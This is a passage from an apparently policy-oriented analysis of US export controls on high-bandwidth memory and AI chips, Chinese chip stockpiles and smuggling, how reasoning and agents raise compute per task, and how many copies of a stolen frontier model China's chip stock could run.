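China can also make its own AI chips, but it needs HBM for them. On 2 December 2024, BIS released a rule restricting HBM sales. The rule sets a threshold for memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* gives the threshold as 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. For a stack of about 110 square millimetres, the controls start at about 220 gigabytes a second. Each of the eight stacks on Nvidia's B300 delivers more than four times that, at about 1,000 gigabytes a second.

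BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* permits some sales of slower HBM. The density must be below 3.3, and the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country. The exporter also must not have a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The rule applies to memory made outside the United States, as the law firm Covington explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A rule limited to memory made in the United States would have achieved little, because the two largest producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

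The export control on HBM does not restrict memory that a manufacturer has already attached to a processor, which falls under the limits for finished chips instead. Every H200 that BIS licenses for China therefore carries 141 gigabytes of HBM that Samsung or SK Hynix could not sell there separately.

According to Covington, BIS said that HBM matters both for making advanced chips and for supplying the memory that AI models need. Heim thinks the rule probably restricts running models more than training them, because training generally needs less memory relative to the amount of arithmetic. A model in use, he told ChinaTalk, needs more memory for its attention mechanism, which reads the cache. The H20 figures support him. But the rule restricts training too, because a chipmaker that runs out of HBM makes fewer chips that can be used for both.

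### Why memory is a chokepoint

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make 97 per cent of the world's HBM, measured in wafers, according to Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip.

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies on top of a logic die. Tiny vertical wires through the silicon connect the layers. To build a stack, the manufacturer grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts them without cracking them, and aligns and bonds the layers. A packaging firm then mounts the stacks and the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires. A fault at any of these steps can ruin the finished part.

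Because different companies make the memory and the processor, a government can restrict one without restricting the other. In China, memory is scarcer than processors. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

### The stockpile

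According to a government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), the rule took effect on 2 December, but companies had until 31 December to comply with most provisions. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory during that month and the nine months of official hints before it. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million stacks from Samsung and that Chinese firms bought another 7 million in the final month. Those 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

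In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim described similar stockpiling of finished chips. DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 Nvidia A100s before the rules tightened, and he expected its large stock of chips to keep it competitive for the foreseeable future.

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stockpile of HBM to run out by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. It thought Huawei would then be unable to make even a million Ascends a year without foreign memory. Epoch AI, in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, estimates that Huawei began 2026 with enough HBM for 280,000 more 910Cs and would use it all that year.

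### Supply in late 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's output in 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. Half of them contain no high-bandwidth memory, so the estimate does not necessarily refute SemiAnalysis.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s |
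| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 4.0 TB/s |

Epoch AI equates the year's output to 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. The memory bandwidth figures in the table add up to the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Chips with foreign HBM account for 44 per cent of that bandwidth, and chips with Chinese HBM account for 25 per cent. As the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to replace most of the foreign share with domestic or smuggled memory.

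The figure of 240,000 may be too high. This version of the 950DT uses four HBM stacks per chip, so that many chips would require about 960,000 working stacks of a recent generation. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping chips with what it calls its own HBM, but had not said who made it.

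CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has only just begun making HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory on Nvidia's B300. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that it is making small quantities. In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get roughly two to three times as many working chips from the same wafers.

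Earlier forecasts of China's HBM production in 2026 varied widely. SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would make 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula guessed that China could make 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 chips of the H100's class, but called the estimate highly uncertain. Their arithmetic works only if each "die" is a complete stack (7 million ÷ 8 stacks per chip × a 70 per cent packaging yield = 612,500). The reports from late 2026 fit SemiAnalysis's lower figure better.

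Huawei is also designing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. Huawei and CXMT will present research at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). A better design does little to help China make good stacks in quantity, which has been its difficulty so far.

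Prices point to a shortage. Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026 as memory costs rose. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarises another investigation by The Information, cites a Shenzhen broker who says that the price of a unit of HBM3E rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Some of the increase must come from the worldwide shortage, since even Nvidia is considering less memory for a future chip because of cost and supply. But Popa's sources say unofficial channels in China can charge several times the normal price, which the worldwide shortage doesn't explain.

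Smugglers exploit how the rule treats finished packages. According to Stan, one smuggler designs processors too weak to interest any data centre and has packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp. Grunewald and Akula describe a similar scheme from late 2024 and early 2025, though SemiAnalysis judged that it had ended. Huawei now seems to expect more of this memory. It has told some customers that a future chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some to find the memory themselves.

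Nobody knows how much memory gets through, and The Information's account relies heavily on anonymous dealers. Epoch AI based its estimate on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, which it converted into memory at $15 a gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. The broker's price for the same stack works out to about $167 a gigabyte. That price includes the smugglers' profits and losses, so it isn't what the distributors receive. But if the distributors' prices have risen too, the same revenue represents less memory, and the table's figure of 80,000 chips is too high.

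Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM output to grow quickly, assuming that CXMT will increase the wafers it starts each month for HBM from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's 2028 output would then equal almost a million H100s in arithmetic, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, and 2.8 million in memory bandwidth, or 3.2 per cent. Memory bandwidth is the more relevant measure for writing text, while arithmetic is more relevant for training and reading prompts.

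CXMT may not be able to expand that fast. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found CXMT had enough manufacturing equipment for HBM production only through 2026 or 2027. After that, much would depend on how strictly the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of additional equipment.

### Designs that save memory

Engineers can also get more work out of the memory they have, for example by shrinking the cache. If the caches in the 8-billion-parameter example were a tenth of the size, the H20's output would rise from 3,300 to about 9,250 tokens a second, at which point arithmetic would become the limit. The H100's output would rise from 2,700 to about 27,000. Somala expects the same pattern from DeepSeek's method for compressing the cache, which lets older chips do more but widens the lead of newer ones. He adds that with very long texts, memory is the limit again even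 with the smaller cache.

A thief can't easily add a compact cache to a stolen model, because the structure of the cache is part of the model's design. The thief benefits if the developer has already built one, but otherwise would have to alter the model and train it further.

Lower precision is easier to apply to a finished model. Halving the bytes per parameter doubles the number of parameters a chip can read each second, at some risk to quality. It helps less with the cache, unless the operator also stores the cache at lower precision. Newer Chinese chips can also do arithmetic directly in lower-precision formats. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has no built-in support for the eight-bit number format commonly used for AI models, while the 950 handles both eight-bit and four-bit formats.

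Huawei has tried cheaper memory in the 950PR. Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph that it uses something close to LPDDR, a type of memory common in phones. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but reads it at half the speed. A copy generating 20 tokens a second has 50 milliseconds for each token, in which the 950PR can read only 80 gigabytes. The other 48 gigabytes are of little use for data that the chip must read for every token. The 950DT can read 200 gigabytes in the same time, which is more than its memory holds.

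The 950PR is better suited to reading prompts. It has the same processor dies as the 950DT but uses memory that is in plentiful supply, so Huawei can read prompts on the 950PR and save its HBM for writing responses. In DeepSeek's service, about 42 per cent of the working servers were reading prompts. Moving that work to chips without HBM would therefore reduce the number of HBM chips needed by roughly two-fifths.

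The DeepSeek figures also suggest that an operator would need roughly three chips for processing prompts for every two for generating text. The 950PR has about half the H800's eight-bit arithmetic speed, so 190 servers of 950PRs could replace the 95 H800 servers that process prompts, alongside about 130 servers for generating text. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 give a one-to-one ratio, but the HBM chips can also process prompts. Agents that reuse most of their earlier text need fewer chips for processing prompts.

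Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no further chips with such slow memory, although Epoch AI notes that a severe shortage could change those plans. It also points out that methods for reducing the need for memory bandwidth would help Nvidia's customers too. Such methods would let a thief run more copies of a stolen model without necessarily narrowing the American lead.

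## How long reasoning and agents raise the compute needed per task

The amount of work a fleet can do depends on how long each task occupies a copy, as well as on how many copies are running. At 20 tokens a second, a copy writes a 500-token answer in 25 seconds, but a 500,000-token task takes it about seven hours. Long tasks have become common. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over the seven years to 2025, the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold, while the models grew 4,000-fold. If a stolen model needs this much computation to do its best work, a thief who is short of chips gets less of that work done.

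### Longer reasoning, more attempts and agents

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. The simplest way to use more of it is to let the model think for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, tries different approaches and checks its work before it answers. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim gave the example of a query that used to take one second and now takes ten. For those ten seconds, the query takes up computing capacity that other users could have used.

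An operator can also run the model on the same problem many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time needs 14 attempts for an even chance of solving it and 45 for a 90 per cent chance. The user also has to be able to tell which attempt succeeded. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but a person would have to read 45 draft strategy papers to find a good one.

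Agents use the most compute. An agent that writes software may read some files, change one, run the program, read the error message and try again, hundreds of times. Agents can also work in teams, often called swarms. Fortune (2026) described how the coding company Cursor used hundreds of agents to build a web browser. According to Cursor, planner agents running the best models divide a large goal into pieces, and worker agents, usually running cheaper models, carry them out. Davenport (2026) notes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI had set about 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem by September 2026.

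The main benefit of a swarm is speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, relays an analysis by Ord in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord also found that having ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that rate held up to 10,000 agents, the swarm would work 81 to 625 times as fast as one agent and use 16 to 123 times as many tokens. A thief with few chips and no deadline could use a single agent and save most of those tokens.

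### Tokens and costs per task

*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. The number of tokens rose in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

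AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The last figure looks high, because a working week is about 40 hours and the fitted trend implies at most 40 times as many tokens as for an hour-long task. Breaking into one of AISI's simulated networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, required at least 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

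If the model generates about 1 per cent of these tokens, roughly in line with SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents, a run of 50 million tokens includes 500,000 generated tokens and takes seven hours at 20 tokens a second. A billion-token run takes nearly six days. If an H200 can serve four to 12 agents, as in the memory estimates for a 3-trillion-parameter model, the billion-token run uses 12 to 35 hours of one chip's time. At the 1.4 agents per chip in NVIDIA's results, it uses about 100 hours.

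The cost per attempt has also been modest. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project from March 2026 with the security company Irregular, allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's own runs, of up to 1,000 steps, cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Irregular prefers to measure the cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. At $10 per attempt, each success costs $33 on average if 30 per cent of attempts succeed, and $200 if 5 per cent do.

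Ord had found much higher costs in 2025, using a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an hourly rate. For OpenAI's o3, the rate was $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. A task of that length, which o3 would fail half the time, therefore cost about $525. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from an older model.

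Ord saw moderate evidence that even the hourly rate was rising as models took on longer tasks. AISI's trend suggests otherwise. In that trend, tokens grow with task length raised to a power of 1 or less, so the tokens needed per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer. However, AISI took the success that used the fewest tokens by any model, while Ord looked at what each model costs near the limit of its ability, where much of the spending achieves little.

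### Ord's rule of thumb

Extra thinking can partly replace a bigger training run. Ord's essay on AI governance cites earlier research which found that ten times as much inference often improves a model as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord therefore suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

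A model given 100 times as much inference compute per task performs as if it had been pre-trained with 25 times as much compute, because two orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 1.4 of pre-training. However, a fleet can then take on only one-hundredth as many tasks.

Ord says this leaves the fleet able to handle 1 per cent of the tasks it could have handled if the improvement had come from pre-training. That overstates the difference, because more pre-training usually means a bigger model. He explains in an appendix that developers usually split extra training compute equally between more parameters and more data, so 25 times the compute gives a model with five times the parameters. Each token then takes about five times the computation, and the fleet can handle about 20 per cent as many tasks as it could with the original model. In this example, getting the improvement from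 inference still takes whoever runs the model about 20 times as much compute per task as getting it from pre-training.

When Ord wrote, the most striking case was o3, which OpenAI had shown using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Under the rule, that increase is equivalent to about 630 times as much pre-training compute (2.8 orders of magnitude). That was a demonstration, but runs of tens of millions of tokens have since become ordinary in testing.

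### What a thief with a tenth of the chips can do

Suppose a thief runs the same model as its owner, equally efficiently, on a tenth of the chips. The thief can attempt a tenth as many tasks and spend as much on each as the owner does, or attempt more tasks and spend less on each. Ord's rule gives a rough idea of the cost in quality:

| Tasks, relative to the owner | Compute per task | Quality, as equivalent pre-training |
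|---|---|---|
| 100% | one-tenth | one-fifth |
| 50% | one-fifth | about one-third |
| 10% | the same | the same |
| 1% | 10 times | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 100 times | 25 times |

According to Ord, pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. A thief who tried to match the owner's number of tasks would therefore give up about as much as one year's growth in pre-training compute gained in that period.

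AISI estimates from its hacking tests that, with up to 50 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person 14 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth as many, they have the same chance only on tasks of about two hours, a seventh as long. A thief with a twentieth of the owner's chips could lose even more. Many attempts end before they reach the limit, so cutting it to a twentieth reduces total compute by a smaller factor, and the thief would have to cut it further to run as many attempts.

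On long tasks, then, "lower quality" often means failure. No model that AISI tested could complete the 20-hour network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an agent limited to 3 million would have stopped far short of finishing. Schneider concluded in the ChinaTalk interview that longer thinking made the case for export controls "even stronger", and Heim agreed. These measurements support that conclusion for a state that wants to use a stolen model throughout its economy.

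### Spending more on fewer tasks

A larger pre-training run raises the compute needed for every later use of the model, but an operator can choose how much reasoning to use on each task. Ord imagines using 1,000 times the usual compute on a deep mathematics problem and only the usual amount on questions that need little thought. A thief whose total output is far below the owner's could still match or exceed the owner's usual compute per task on the tasks the thief cares about most.

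Ord's appendix shows how cheap a short list of tasks would be. Leaving out the later stages of training and some constants, the total computation over a model's life is roughly

*C* ≈ *ND* + *dNI*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of tasks and *I* the number of tokens written per task. Running the model takes more computation than pre-training it once *dI* is greater than *D*. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that takes 10 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Agents get there much sooner. At 500,000 newly written tokens each, 20 million agent tasks are enough, and at 10 million tokens each, one million.

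Now suppose the thief has just 1,000 important tasks and generates 10 million tokens for each. The total is 10 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used in training. A state that could not have trained the model could still have enough compute for this.

Having more chips than the thief doesn't help the owner much on any single task, unless the owner runs many agents on it in parallel. An agent working alone writes one token after another, so its speed depends on the chips serving it, not on how many other chips the owner has. The thief's agent would be slower if its chips were worse, but a few extra days may not matter for a task worth stealing a model for.

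### Where extra thinking stops helping

The thief may also be able to save compute by stopping attempts early, with little loss in success rate. In AISI's tests with Irregular, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 5 to 10 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 25 to 50 million, which took five times as many extra tokens. Only about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks needed the increase from 10 to 50 million. A thief who stopped every attempt at 10 million would lose those tasks but save up to four-fifths of the tokens used in the longest attempts, including the many that would have failed anyway.

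Ord's figures for 2025 show the same pattern in dollars. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks were less than three times as long but cost about 25 times as much. For each model, Ord identifies a "sweet spot" where the cost per hour is lowest. A thief with too few chips could limit the model to tasks near that point and avoid the hardest ones.

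How soon extra compute stops helping depends on the task. It helps most when an agent can check its progress, for instance by running its code or trying out an attack. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model that AISI tried stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI also mentions METR results suggesting that some software tasks do not benefit from very large limits.

METR's latest tests included tasks that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show whether extra reasoning would have helped. If it adds little to such work, a thief with few chips is at no great disadvantage there, but the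 stolen model is also of little use for it.

People disagree about whether larger swarms can overcome these limits. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that larger swarms will bring dramatic gains in capability.

### Thinking that is already in the weights

The points above assume that the model does its reasoning when someone uses it. In Ord's second scenario, the reasoning happens during training, so a thief who takes the weights also gets the results of that reasoning. The developer might have a reasoning model write thousands of proofs and programs, keep the best, and train a new model on them. Somala describes a loop in which reasoning models produce training data for a stronger base model, which then becomes a stronger reasoning model.

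DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much skill training can store in a network. After 40 days of training, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing, which required thousands of uses of the network for each move. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A thief who copied the network but lacked the compute to search would still have had a very good player that needed very little compute. But by the standard rating formula, that player would expect to beat the searching version only about once in 200,000 games.

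Ord thought language models might improve through the same cycle, but that it could also stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics. His later work, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, suggests that users will still need much of the compute. It examines reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Ord found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically takes 10,000 times as much of this training. He concludes that most further gains from the method will require models to write far more tokens when they are used.

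Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning seems to work largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps however well the model has been trained. But it gives little weight to the figure of 10,000, which comes mainly from the slopes of two lines on an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axes. Training methods have probably also improved since then.

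Models can also learn to reach the same results with fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Anyone who stole GPT-5.2 would also have gained this efficiency.

### Evidence from newer models

Evidence from 2026 suggests that both of Ord's scenarios are happening, on different kinds of work. Newer models solve some familiar tasks with fewer tokens, though AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks. Newer models also gain more than older ones from very large token limits. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the past year's progress in hacking looked about 60 per cent faster.

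According to Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 improved with more thinking only up to about the largest amount they had used per task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would not have done better with a million. Some recent models keep improving well beyond that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". He thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, and perhaps only in fields where a model can recognise small steps forward.

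The longest tasks that models can do are also getting longer. According to Newsroom America, METR's original measurements showed their length doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated those measurements for METR with much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If the four-month doubling continued and AISI's relationship between human time and tokens held, the number of tokens needed for the longest feasible tasks would grow about four- to eightfold a year. AISI acknowledges that more efficient models could slow that growth.

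A model stolen in late 2026 would therefore need fewer tokens for routine work than one stolen in 2024, but far more for its most impressive work. A thief who wanted that work done on a large scale would run short of chips sooner. A thief with only a few such tasks could give each more compute than the developer ever used per task in training. With compute extrapolation, the model might then perform better than it had in any of the developer's tests.

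## How many copies a chip-restricted country could run

China, the usual example in this debate, will probably end 2026 with AI chips inside its borders equivalent to about 3.5 million Nvidia H100s. Half of those could run roughly two million coding agents at once on a large stolen model, or tens of millions of lighter conversations. American companies have around ten times as much computing power. These figures are rough, and the biggest uncertainties are how many chips smugglers have brought in and how many of China's chips are installed and working.

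### Chips in China at the end of 2025

In a RAND commentary in spring 2025, Heim put China's share of computing capacity at 12 per cent and the United States' share at 77 per cent. Heim estimated that the three million dies TSMC had made for Huawei were equivalent to about one million H100s.

Newer estimates use H100-equivalents, which convert different chips into a number of H100s based on their arithmetic speed. Aqib Zakaria made the most detailed count in the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written in spring 2026.

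| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

China had access to 2.8 million chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips rented in other countries. That is about 14 per cent of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, China had 1.8 million, or 9 per cent.

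Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the domestic figure, less than Heim's figure of one million. One reason is that Huawei had not yet turned all its dies into chips. The 600,000 Ascend 910Bs in Zakaria's count have one die each and the 650,000 910Cs have two, for a total of 1.9 million dies.

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of China's chip stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists believe left the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles.

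Two alleged schemes supply almost nine-tenths of the chips in the first estimate, so one new case can change the result substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme worth about $2.5 billion. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

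Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. Adding its estimate of smuggled chips brings the total inside China to 1.9 million, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million. The two counts are not independent, because Zakaria took much of his data from Epoch AI. A reader of his article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s.

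These totals understate how much text the chips can generate. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow. But they have as much memory bandwidth as almost 1.8 million H100s, so for generating text alone, they provide nearly as much capacity as the whole national stock appears to have when measured by arithmetic.

### Huawei's output in 2026

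Feith (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow, cited projections for 2026 of about 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee. The projections come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress.

"US production" here means chips from American companies, regardless of who buys them or where they are made. IFP assumes that three-quarters of the chips not sold to China go to the United States and the rest to its partners. That gives the United States about 5.2 million, 31 times the 167,000 that IFP expects from all Chinese chip companies. The ratio covers one year's new chips, so it is a poor measure of the chips each country already has.

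IFP counts a B300 as nearly four H100s, so its range for Huawei is 240,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. The main reason for the difference is probably the Ascend 950PR, which avoids scarce high-bandwidth memory. It contributes about 380,000 to Epoch AI's total, and the remaining 500,000 falls within IFP's range. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimates.

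### The H200 sales policy

The January 2026 rule caps total shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By then, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which IFP equates to the computing power of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. Filling those orders would have more than doubled the stock inside China.

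Far fewer H200s reached China. Feith said that none had arrived by April, and thought that resistance in Beijing might be as much the cause as American licensing. A Reuters report in August, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

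In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, and it left Chinese data centres out of its next revenue forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

The number of chips has to be inferred from their price. Epoch AI prices a B300 at roughly $40,000, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) finds that an H200 offers similar memory bandwidth per dollar. This implies that an H200 costs about $24,000, so $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 of them.

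### The stock at the end of 2026

The table below adds the year's new chips to those already in China, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China at the end of 2025 | 1,150 | 1,900 | 3,270 |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 240 | 880 | 880 |
| Other Chinese companies' output | 70 | 260 | 440 |
| Licensed H200s | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 0 | 310 | 480 |
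| **Total** | **1,460** | **3,450** | **5,170** |

The low column starts from the bottom of each of Zakaria's ranges and uses IFP's lowest projection for Huawei. The high column starts from the top of his ranges for legal and domestic chips and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. The low and middle columns put other Chinese companies' computing power at about 30 per cent of Huawei's, based on Zakaria's count. The high column uses 50 per cent, an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that IFP cites.

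No one has published a good estimate of smuggling in 2026. The middle and high columns assume that it continued at its 2025 pace, as estimated by Zakaria and Epoch AI respectively. It may have slowed, since Epoch AI notes that several large operations have run into trouble. The items are also unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges, or all at the top, so the true total is probably well inside these limits.

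### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, chiefly in Southeast Asia. Zakaria estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper limit is so high because outsiders know little about the cloud companies' customers.

These chips would be a poor choice for running stolen weights, because whoever runs the data centre could discover the model or shut it down, and the American rule of November 2026 makes it harder to rent anonymously. Renting could still help indirectly if Chinese companies moved ordinary work to foreign data centres, which would free chips at home for the stolen model. The estimates below leave out rented chips, so they may be somewhat low for a state that planned ahead.

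### From chips to running copies

Suppose that half of the chips in China are installed, working and assigned to the stolen model. Using half of a computing supply to run models is not unusual. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

How many copies a chip can run depends on the work they do. The earlier figures were about 42 copies per H800 for DeepSeek's own service and 1.4 coding agents per H200 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent.

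| Stock in China | Chips running the stolen model | Conversations (42 per chip) | Coding agents (1.4 per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 730,000 | 31 million | 1.0 million |
| Middle | 1.7 million | 72 million | 2.4 million |
| High | 2.6 million | 109 million | 3.6 million |

The number of copies varies thirtyfold with the workload, far more than with the uncertainty about the chip stock. The column for agents better fits a leading American model, which would probably be larger than V4 Pro and most valuable on long tasks. With the same software, each chip might run fewer than 1.4 agents on a model of 3 trillion parameters. Better software could raise that figure, since each chip could run four to 12 agents if memory were the only limit.

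### Idle chips, power and software

The assumption that half the chips could serve the stolen model may be too generous. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because chips are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, the country would need 431,000 installed, plus 128,000 for training.

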